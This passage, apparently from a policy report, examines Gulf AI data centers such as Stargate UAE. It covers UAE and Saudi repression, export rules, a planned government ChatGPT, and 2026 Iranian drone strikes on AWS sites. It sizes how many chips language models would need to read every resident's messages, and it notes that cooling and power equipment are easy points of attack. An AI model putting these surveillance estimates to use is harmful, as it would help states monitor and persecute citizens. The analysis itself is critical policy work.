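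The American government knows about the UAE's record. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* quoted Freedom House's finding that Emirati security agencies hack perceived opponents of the government. Freedom House's 2025 internet freedom report, *United Arab Emirates*, gave the country 28 points out of 100, and none of the six available for protecting users from state surveillance.

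### Prison for speech

In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking the president for democratic reforms. A mass trial of signatories and other activists ended in 2013 with 69 convictions and prison terms of seven to 15 years, according to MENA Rights Group's *The “UAE84” case* (2026). The authorities kept most of them in prison after they completed their sentences, and in December 2023 began trying many of them again. In July 2024 a court handed down 43 life sentences, and on June 26, 2025, the Federal Supreme Court raised the number to 67.

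The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention ruled in 2013 that the UAE was holding 61 of the first group arbitrarily. In May 2023 it found that the UAE was still detaining 12 men past the end of their terms because they were human rights defenders. The Emirati authorities accused the defendants in the second trial of running a secret terrorist organization and told UN experts that the charges were "materially distinct" from those of 2013, which had not included financing terrorism. The experts objected that the alleged acts predated the 2014 counterterrorism law, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *United Arab Emirates*.

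The UAE also pursues critics abroad. In January 2025 Lebanon handed the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdul Rahman Al-Qaradawi to the UAE, which wanted him over a video he had posted from Syria criticizing the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments. At the end of that year his family and lawyers still had no access to him, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025*.

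The war with Iran led to a new wave of arrests in the UAE. In March 2026 prosecutors charged 21 people under the cybercrime law over videos of Iranian strikes, including a 60-year-old British tourist who had deleted his recording when the police asked (Peters 2026, *UAE charges 21 people with cybercrimes*). Police also arrested an Indian student who had sent a video to his family's group chat. These accounts come from Detained in Dubai, an organization that helps people arrested in the UAE. Abu Dhabi's authorities separately announced 45 arrests, saying that misleading posts could endanger public safety (Fakti, *UAE arrests for sharing videos of Iranian strikes*). The UAE's ambassador in London said the rules protected people from falling debris.

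A wartime government has a reason to stop people from showing an enemy where its missiles landed, but that does not explain charging someone who had already deleted his video. In November, Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reported that the authorities had arbitrarily detained at least five Shia foreign residents since the war began.

Saudi courts have imposed even harsher sentences for online posts. In July 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed Al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over five tweets from an anonymous account with fewer than ten followers, according to *On the fourth anniversary of the arrest of retired teacher* (2026) by the Saudi rights group SANAD. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News he was embarrassed by the sentence, and in September 2024 the court replaced it with 30 years in prison. A UN working group found Al-Ghamdi's detention arbitrary.

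Foreigners are at risk there too. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) documents eight visitors whom the authorities arrested between 2022 and 2025 for social media posts, some written before they arrived. One of the eight, the British bank analyst Ahmed al-Doush, is serving five years.

### What more chips would add

Matching faces takes little computing. Dubai's Oyoon system was helping to make arrests in 2018, years before Nvidia sold any of the chips now in dispute. If each of Dubai's 300,000 cameras captures five faces a second, and each match takes about 20 billion operations, a typical figure for this kind of software, then about 90 H100s could match every face captured. This assumes each H100 runs at a third of its top speed, or about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Finding the faces in the video takes more computing, though many cameras can do that themselves.

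Language models could change surveillance much more, because a state that intercepts everyone's messages has until now needed people to read them. Suppose each UAE resident sends 100 short messages a day, talks on the phone for half an hour and writes a few emails. That comes to about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words. Someone reading for eight hours a day could keep up with about 16 residents, so the government would need almost 700,000 full-time readers to cover 11 million people. (Freedom House gives the population as 9.4 million, which would lower all these figures a little.)

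A language model needs about two operations per weight to read a token. A model with 70 billion weights, the size of Abu Dhabi's K2 Think V2, therefore needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, and one H100 running it can read about 2,400 tokens a second. The whole population would produce about 1.3 million tokens a second on average, enough to occupy about 530 H100s. Transcribing the calls would take more, about 2,300 H100s for 5.5 million hours of talk a day if each can transcribe 100 calls at once.

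| Kind of monitoring | H100 equivalents | Share of Stargate UAE's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Read every message and call once, with a 70-billion-weight model | 2,800 | 1 percent |
| The same, with a model ten times larger | 7,600 | 3 percent |
| Process a million tokens a day about each resident, with the larger model | 540,000 | 210 percent |

The volumes are guesses, and the estimate leaves out evening peaks and any reports the model writes about suspicious messages. But even if the first figure is ten times too low, the system would need only about a third of the computing power that the Commerce Department let G42 buy in November 2025. Mass reading of messages is therefore a weak argument against a gigawatt site in particular, because a government could do it with a few thousand chips, which G42 probably already has.

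The last row describes something closer to a full-time investigator for every resident, who would compare each new message with old ones, look up the person's contacts and follow leads. That would take about a quarter of the 2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects at the full gigawatt. Later halls will presumably have faster chips than the first phase. There is no public evidence that any Gulf government plans this kind of surveillance, but it is the use for which very large sites would matter, and its cost will fall as chips and models improve.

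For now, the agencies would probably find it harder to get the messages than to read them. Phone companies can hand over ordinary calls and texts, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the UAE restricts voice calls on WhatsApp and Skype and bans the encrypted app Signal. Encryption helps explain these restrictions. It also explains the use of spyware, which takes messages from the phone itself. A language model could help choose whose phone to hack, but it cannot break the encryption.

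Data centers in the country give the authorities new data to request. OpenAI now lets some business, education and public-sector customers keep the processing of their prompts and replies on chips inside the UAE, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Customers may want this to meet local rules or to keep data out of American hands. It also lets Emirati police seek employees' and students' prompts locally, when they would otherwise have to ask a company or court abroad.

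### What the export rule says about use

The July 2026 rule lets Emirati government agencies and the armed forces receive AI chips without a license. The general restrictions in American export law still apply, but they mostly concern weapons, military intelligence in certain countries and buyers BIS has listed by name. The rule's text in the Federal Register contains no condition about surveillance, censorship or human rights. BIS has blacklisted Chinese companies over surveillance in Xinjiang and could do the same to an Emirati agency.

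The rule also makes it easier for approved agencies to get goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers much police equipment. Other limits on license exceptions may still exclude some of these items. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, and each of those applications would have given officials a chance to ask what the buyer wanted the goods for.

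It isn't clear whether the approval covers the police forces that run Falcon Eye and Oyoon, because they belong to the emirates of Abu Dhabi and Dubai and the rule doesn't define "government agencies of the UAE". If the police were an approved end user, G42, which also needs no license, could provide the computing.

BIS justified the rule partly by citing the UAE's promise to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. Amnesty International reported in May 2025 that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported Chinese guided bombs and howitzers to Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, used them. The UAE denies arming the group. The weapons were not American, but the finding is relevant to how far BIS can rely on the UAE's promise.

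### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

The host government may also influence what the models tell people. In February 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's own use (Albergotti, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

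OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. The public would keep using the global version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI plans to withhold content that Emirati law forbids and tell users when it does so.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own rules for local versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Wherever its models run, the rules forbid uses that enable mass surveillance or persecution, or that erode participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also commits to letting localization change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and to telling users what kind of information is missing and why.

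A chatbot cannot follow that last rule and also promote the monarchy's line on questions such as the 2013 trial, unless that line matches the facts. The rule may not cover a version for government staff, however, because that might not count as a consumer product, and OpenAI did not say in its post whether it does. The company also did not explain how it would check that a government was not using a model to monitor people, which could look like ordinary document analysis. Its rules also have no force over open models, which Emirati agencies can run on their own chips.

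Even with full disclosure, the public version could withhold a great deal. Emirati law punishes spreading rumors and criticizing the authorities, so a chatbot that followed it strictly would repeatedly have to tell users that it could not answer. Users would at least know that something was missing, which readers of a censored newspaper rarely learn.

Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models harder to control than social media because the models' answers vary between attempts, users can trick them past restrictions, and dissidents can run open models on a phone. These are good reasons to doubt that censorship will be complete, but most people will use whatever assistant is easiest to reach.

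No published study appears to have measured how a Gulf version's answers differ from the global version's. Researchers could test this by asking both versions the same questions in Arabic, English and Hindi, on topics such as Mansoor or the war in Sudan. Because answers vary, they would need to ask each question many times and count the refusals, missing facts and notices that something was left out. Outsiders could already do this with the public ChatGPT, but testing the government version would require access from OpenAI or G42.

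### "Democratic" AI

Stargate UAE is also the first test of OpenAI's promise to spread AI built on democratic principles. Critics quoted in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* doubt that a site in the UAE can fit that description. "Any restriction to free speech that applies today would also apply to OpenAI," one political adviser said. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Chinese AI systems already used for surveillance in the UAE will remain there for years.

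OpenAI's strongest argument is that ChatGPT gives users access to information. An Emirati student who can ask the global ChatGPT about the 2011 petition has a better source than the local press, and would lose it if a Chinese assistant took its place. The test described above could check this. Critics mostly object that the deal gives an unelected government more computing power, money and prestige. Both arguments could be right. But "democratic" is a strange word for a site where neither voters nor an independent court can restrain the owner, even if the model it serves answers freely. Those who want a coalition of democracies to control frontier AI use the word to mean that kind of accountability.

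### Has engagement changed anything?

Events since 2023 give little support to the hope, common among supporters of closer ties, that working with American companies will improve how Gulf governments behave. The second mass trial opened in December 2023, while Dubai was hosting the UN climate conference. Microsoft invested in G42 the following April, and the life sentences came in July. The Supreme Court added 24 more life sentences in June 2025, six weeks after Trump helped launch the Abu Dhabi campus. BIS issued its July 2026 rule exactly two years after the first life sentences and four months after the wartime arrests.

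Ties with the United States did not prevent a harsher crackdown in the UAE. Hamad Al-Shamsi of the Emirates Detainees Advocacy Centre, quoted by the advocacy group CAP Freedom of Conscience, said he had raised awareness of the mass trials for years, "but nothing has changed". This sequence of events does not show that American investment made things worse, because the UAE held its first mass trial long before these deals and the war explains some of the arrests in 2026.

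Liloia (2025), in *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI*, argues that the effect may run the other way, with countries becoming less willing to press the UAE about its conduct the more they depend on Emirati AI. There is a little evidence for this outside AI. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* criticizes Britain for leaving explicit human rights protections out of its planned trade agreement with the Gulf states. But governments were putting trade first before AI became important, so the chip deals may have changed less than Liloia fears.

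International pressure has sometimes helped individual prisoners, at least in Saudi Arabia. Al-Ghamdi's death sentence was overturned after an international outcry. ALQST (2026), a Saudi rights group, says intense pressure from abroad also helped reduce the sentence of Salma al-Shehab, a Leeds University doctoral student jailed for feminist tweets. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that she was among at least 44 prisoners the kingdom released between December 2024 and February 2025, while it continued to arrest others. In December 2025 UN experts wrote to Riyadh about a long new sentence given to the activist Mohammed al-Bajadi after a retrial (UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders, *Saudi Arabia*), and the Saudi government replied the following month.

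G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers when Washington made clear that access to American chips depended on it. Neither the published UAE rule nor the Qatar announcement makes chips conditional on releasing prisoners or limiting surveillance, so nobody knows whether the Gulf governments would have agreed to such terms. Humain still needs licenses, and BIS could use one to forbid the company from supplying computing for mass surveillance. Saudi Arabia could refuse, but it would have to weigh refusal against its plans for several gigawatts of data centers that depend on American chips.

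## Can the sites be defended in a war?

The Gulf's plans for several gigawatts of data centers depend on keeping the sites running during a war. In March 2026 Iran answered American and Israeli attacks by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Some drones hit Amazon data centers, and more than eight months later Amazon's cloud service had not fully recovered in either the UAE or Bahrain.

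### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs its UAE service from three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers. Customers who spread their systems across zones can keep working if one fails. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck a data center in one zone and started a fire, AWS (2026) wrote in its status log. Firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators. Customers who had spread their systems across zones stayed online, though some had trouble changing their network settings.

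At about 10 a.m. the next day, a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes. It was still March 1 on the American West Coast, which may be why many accounts date all the strikes to March 1. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, but with two UAE zones down, customers often could not read or save data, and nobody could start new machines in the UAE region.

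AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that another had struck near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire systems caused more damage. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* listed outages at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, two payment companies, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app.

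On March 2 AWS expected repairs to take "at least a day". In April it lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site after the first strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. On May 6 the database company MongoDB was still warning that two UAE zones were badly impaired and that its customers could not run or move anything in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

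On September 15 AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most Bahrain customers had moved before April on AWS's advice, Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Its log still listed both regions as disrupted in mid-November.

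The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, Tom's Hardware reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Bahrain site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", according to EnterpriseAM. The American military uses Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

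Keeping military work out of a data center may not protect it from Iran, because an American connection seems to be enough to make a site a target. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for putting the data centers to military as well as civilian use, but Iran's later threats were much broader. In late March the Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Apple and G42. In April they threatened Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (2026).

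### How little an attacker has to hit

An attacker can stop a cluster by cutting off its cooling, without damaging any chips. A server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, enough to warm a tonne of steel by one degree Celsius every three or four seconds. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips will probably have to shut down within a minute or so.

A data center's cooling and power equipment is hard to hide or protect. Cooling towers must release heat into the open air, and transformers and generators usually stand outside the main building. Brookings notes that disabling any of these can take a large cluster offline. Backup generators help when the grid fails, but they did not help AWS once its building was on fire.

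If an attack destroys only the equipment outside the building, the owner keeps the chips and can restart after repairs. Repairs could be slow, since large transformers now take four or five years to arrive in the United States. Gulf operators could store spares on site, though a second strike might destroy those too. If fire or water damages the computers, the owner has to replace the chips as well, which other companies are also waiting to buy.

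Iran could also attack the data center's fuel supply instead of the data center itself. The full 5 GW campus would need about a billion cubic feet of gas a day, which has to pass through processing plants and pipelines. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil-processing sites and interrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production, according to CSIS. Yemen's Houthis, who are allied with Iran, claimed responsibility.

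### The cost of attack and defense

A Shahed, the Iranian attack drone, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 by public estimates. A Patriot PAC-3 MSE, one of the main American interceptor missiles, costs about $4 million. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt costs about $30 billion according to Reuters, or $37.9 billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

The table assumes that each drone costs $35,000, that defenders fire one Patriot missile at each, and that they stop 95 percent of the drones. The 95 percent figure is invented, but it is fairly generous to the defenders.

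| Drones launched | Cost to the attacker | Cost of the interceptors | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $350,000 | $40 million | 40 percent |
| 50 | $1.8 million | $200 million | 92 percent |
| 100 | $3.5 million | $400 million | 99 percent |

The defender spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker, and a large attack would probably still land at least one hit. But Epoch estimates that each 100 MW hall at Stargate UAE costs about $3.8 billion, so spending even $400 million on missiles to save one would be worthwhile.

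The harder limit is the number of interceptor missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered a little over 600 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025 to all customers combined, so six attacks of 100 drones could use up a year's production. Gulf governments therefore need cheaper defenses against drones, such as guns, jamming and the small interceptor drones that Ukraine makes for a few thousand dollars each. These could make a Shahed cheaper to shoot down than to build, but they are of little use against ballistic missiles.

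Abu Dhabi is only about 250 km from the Iranian coast, so defenders there have little time to react. A Shahed drone could cover that distance in under an hour and a half, and a ballistic missile in a few minutes.

Emirati officials are considering air defenses, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and some underground halls for the rest of the campus, according to Reuters' sources. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Burying the computers would protect the chips, but the cooling towers would remain exposed because they have to release the heat outside.

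Security consultants told Forbes that advanced security can take up to 5 percent of construction costs, EnterpriseAM reported. For Stargate UAE, 5 percent would be $1.5 billion if applied to the whole project, including chips, or about $500 million if applied only to the buildings and their power and cooling, which make up perhaps a third of the total.

The consultants' examples were fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, none of which would stop a drone. A single Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion, so the 5 percent figure is probably too low for a site that needs its own air defense. It also leaves out the cost of digging. Brookings doubts that even expensive hardening would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect a site's power supply.

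### Is training more exposed than inference?

A strike need not destroy much of a training run, because developers save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can send them abroad. If a full checkpoint, with the weights and the training software's record of recent adjustments, takes up 10 terabytes, a 100-gigabit-per-second line could carry it to Texas in under 15 minutes. A developer that sent a checkpoint abroad every hour would lose about an hour of work, while one that kept its checkpoints only in Abu Dhabi could lose the whole run, as some AWS customers lost their data.

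The computing power is much harder to replace. Suppose drones disable the first phase of Stargate UAE on day 40 of a 70-day run. Abilene has about four times the computing power, so it could finish the remaining 30 days in a little over a week, though OpenAI would have to delay Abilene's other work. The full one-gigawatt site, with newer chips, would have about twice Abilene's present computing power. If it went down with 30 days of a run left, Abilene would need about 60 days to finish. A company with no other large cluster would have to wait for repairs or rent one.

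Customers would notice a strike on a data center used for inference sooner than a strike on one used for training, but the company could recover faster. OpenAI could send requests to data centers in other countries within minutes, and it could probably manage without the lost chips, since the site's first phase would provide only about 6 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

Rerouting requests abroad doesn't help customers who chose Abu Dhabi to keep their data inside the UAE, and it might break local rules. They would have to wait for service to return unless they had agreed beforehand on a backup in another country. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM found that no Gulf state has a similar arrangement yet.

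A Gulf site is a poor place for a company's only large training cluster but tolerable for a small share of its inference. Splitting the UAE campus into a network of sites would limit the damage from any one strike, though it would make large pretraining runs harder.

### Cables and cargo

Customers outside the Gulf reach its data centers mostly through undersea cables. In 2024, four cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting roughly a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Many people blamed the Houthis, who deny it, but a dragging anchor could also have caused the damage. Repairs took months, partly because ships needed permission to work off Yemen.

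Cutting cables would do less harm to an AI site than to most businesses that depend on the internet, because text takes up little of a cable's capacity. A single surviving cable could keep the site connected to its customers, though data would travel a longer route and arrive with some delay. The UAE also has cable landings at Fujairah, on the open sea beyond the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar lies entirely inside the Gulf, so it depends more on cables through the strait and on land lines across Saudi Arabia.

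Iran has also closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) attributes some construction delays to the closure. Chips are the easiest cargo to reroute, since roughly 20 large cargo planes could carry all the servers for the first phase. Transformers, turbines and chillers mostly travel by ship. Contractors can unload them at Fujairah and truck them across the country, but Iran can attack that port as well. A long closure would therefore delay building new halls more than installing chips in finished ones.

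### The builders' answer

Supporters reply that the war has not stopped construction. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure, and other analysts told EnterpriseAM in October that work had continued on more than $100 billion of major projects, with no broad stoppages. Khazna still expected to deliver the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in the fourth quarter. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

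These facts show that the owners are willing to take the risk, but they are little evidence of whether a site could survive an attack. Iran has not struck Stargate UAE, and most of the construction took place after the fighting had eased from its peak in March and April. Only $2 billion of Microsoft's total was new, and companies have good reason to finish buildings they have already partly paid for.

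Decisions about new projects are more revealing, and companies are cautious about them. Gok said several international developers had told him that their boards were warier of further investment in the region. Sam Winter-Levy, the Carnegie researcher who opposed the Gulf deals before the war, thinks many companies are waiting to see what happens. According to Tom's Hardware, which cited The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, well over a year after the launch. The war may not be the reason, since OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress", but without a lease the company can still leave cheaply.

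Houthi attacks forced the Saudi government to postpone its annual investment conference. Egyptian companies are trying to win business away from the Gulf with an initial $400 million for data centers. That is tiny compared with the Gulf projects, so investors have not moved on a large scale.

Insurers have been more cautious than builders. EnterpriseAM reported a sharp increase in insurance costs but gave no figures and quoted no insurer. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. An extra annual premium of 0.9 percent of Stargate UAE's $30 billion value would be about $270 million. That is more than the site would save on electricity, even if power cost $30 less per megawatt-hour in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. The actual premium could be lower or several times higher.

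Soliman replies that Ukraine has shown how to build and expand computing "under the constant threat of Russian invasion". Ukraine's experience supports him on keeping services running, but not on protecting large sites. A week before the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's parliament let government agencies store data in foreign clouds. A Russian missile hit a government data center soon afterward, and officials kept working largely because they had moved their data to other European countries. An Emirati bank could protect its data the same way, but the owner of a $30 billion cluster could not move its chips abroad at a week's notice. Ukraine also has no data center anywhere near the size of Stargate UAE.

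### The threat of late November

Iran renewed its threat on November 30, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would attack the data centers that American companies are building in the region. He predicted an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929 and said, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" (WSVN, *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*).

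The economic prediction is not credible. The sites under construction would hold about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the global data center market by 2030. Investors might panic if a site were destroyed, but American developers would still have most of their machines.

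The military threat is more believable, because Iran has already hit data centers in two countries. Gulf News reports that Gulf air defenses have also intercepted many attacks. But debris from an intercepted drone still slightly damaged the front of a Dubai building that Oracle uses. Rezaei named no specific sites, and Trump had said earlier in November that he was "highly unlikely" to order a return to war, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

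The war could also restart without such an order. The two sides signed a ceasefire in June, but it collapsed after Iran fired on tankers. The United States has since blockaded Iran's ports and occasionally struck Iranian targets, and Rezaei said Iran was preparing to break the blockade. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* noted that no attack had yet followed the interview.

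### Do American data centers bring American protection?

Shortly before the strikes, CSIS argued that computing power would tie Washington to the Gulf much as oil did. American companies place valuable equipment there, within reach of Iran and its allies, and a president who calls AI vital to national security can hardly leave it undefended. Defending it would conflict with the administration's 2025 National Security Strategy, which described the Middle East as less important than it used to be.

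The war has not really tested this argument. American forces were in the Gulf long before the AI deals, and Iran struck the data centers because a war was already under way. The fighting since June has been about ships. American forces bombed an unmanned Iranian vessel on November 29 because it was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington has not publicly cited protecting a data center as a reason for any strike. The sites hold about 1 percent of the world's compute, so they probably add little to the commitments that oil and military bases already created. If the Gulf builds the 7.5 GW it plans for about 2030, the pressure to defend them could be much stronger.

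Data centers could also make Washington more reluctant to fight. Rezaei's threat and the April threat against Stargate UAE were both conditional on an American attack. Each new site gives Iran another American asset to threaten, so a president considering strikes on Iranian power plants would have to weigh the possible loss of a $30 billion cluster. Emirati leaders may welcome that caution, since their cities are also in range. Their support for the American campaign helped them get easier access to chips, but it also gave Iran another reason to attack.

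The most direct burden on the United States would be supplying interceptors, because Patriot missiles that guard a data center are not available for American bases, Ukraine or Taiwan. The present site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the base's air defenses may cover it. However, Iran has repeatedly attacked the base, so the campus is also close to a military target. Spreading the remaining halls as far as the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah would move them away from Al Dhafra but give the UAE and its American partners many more places to defend.
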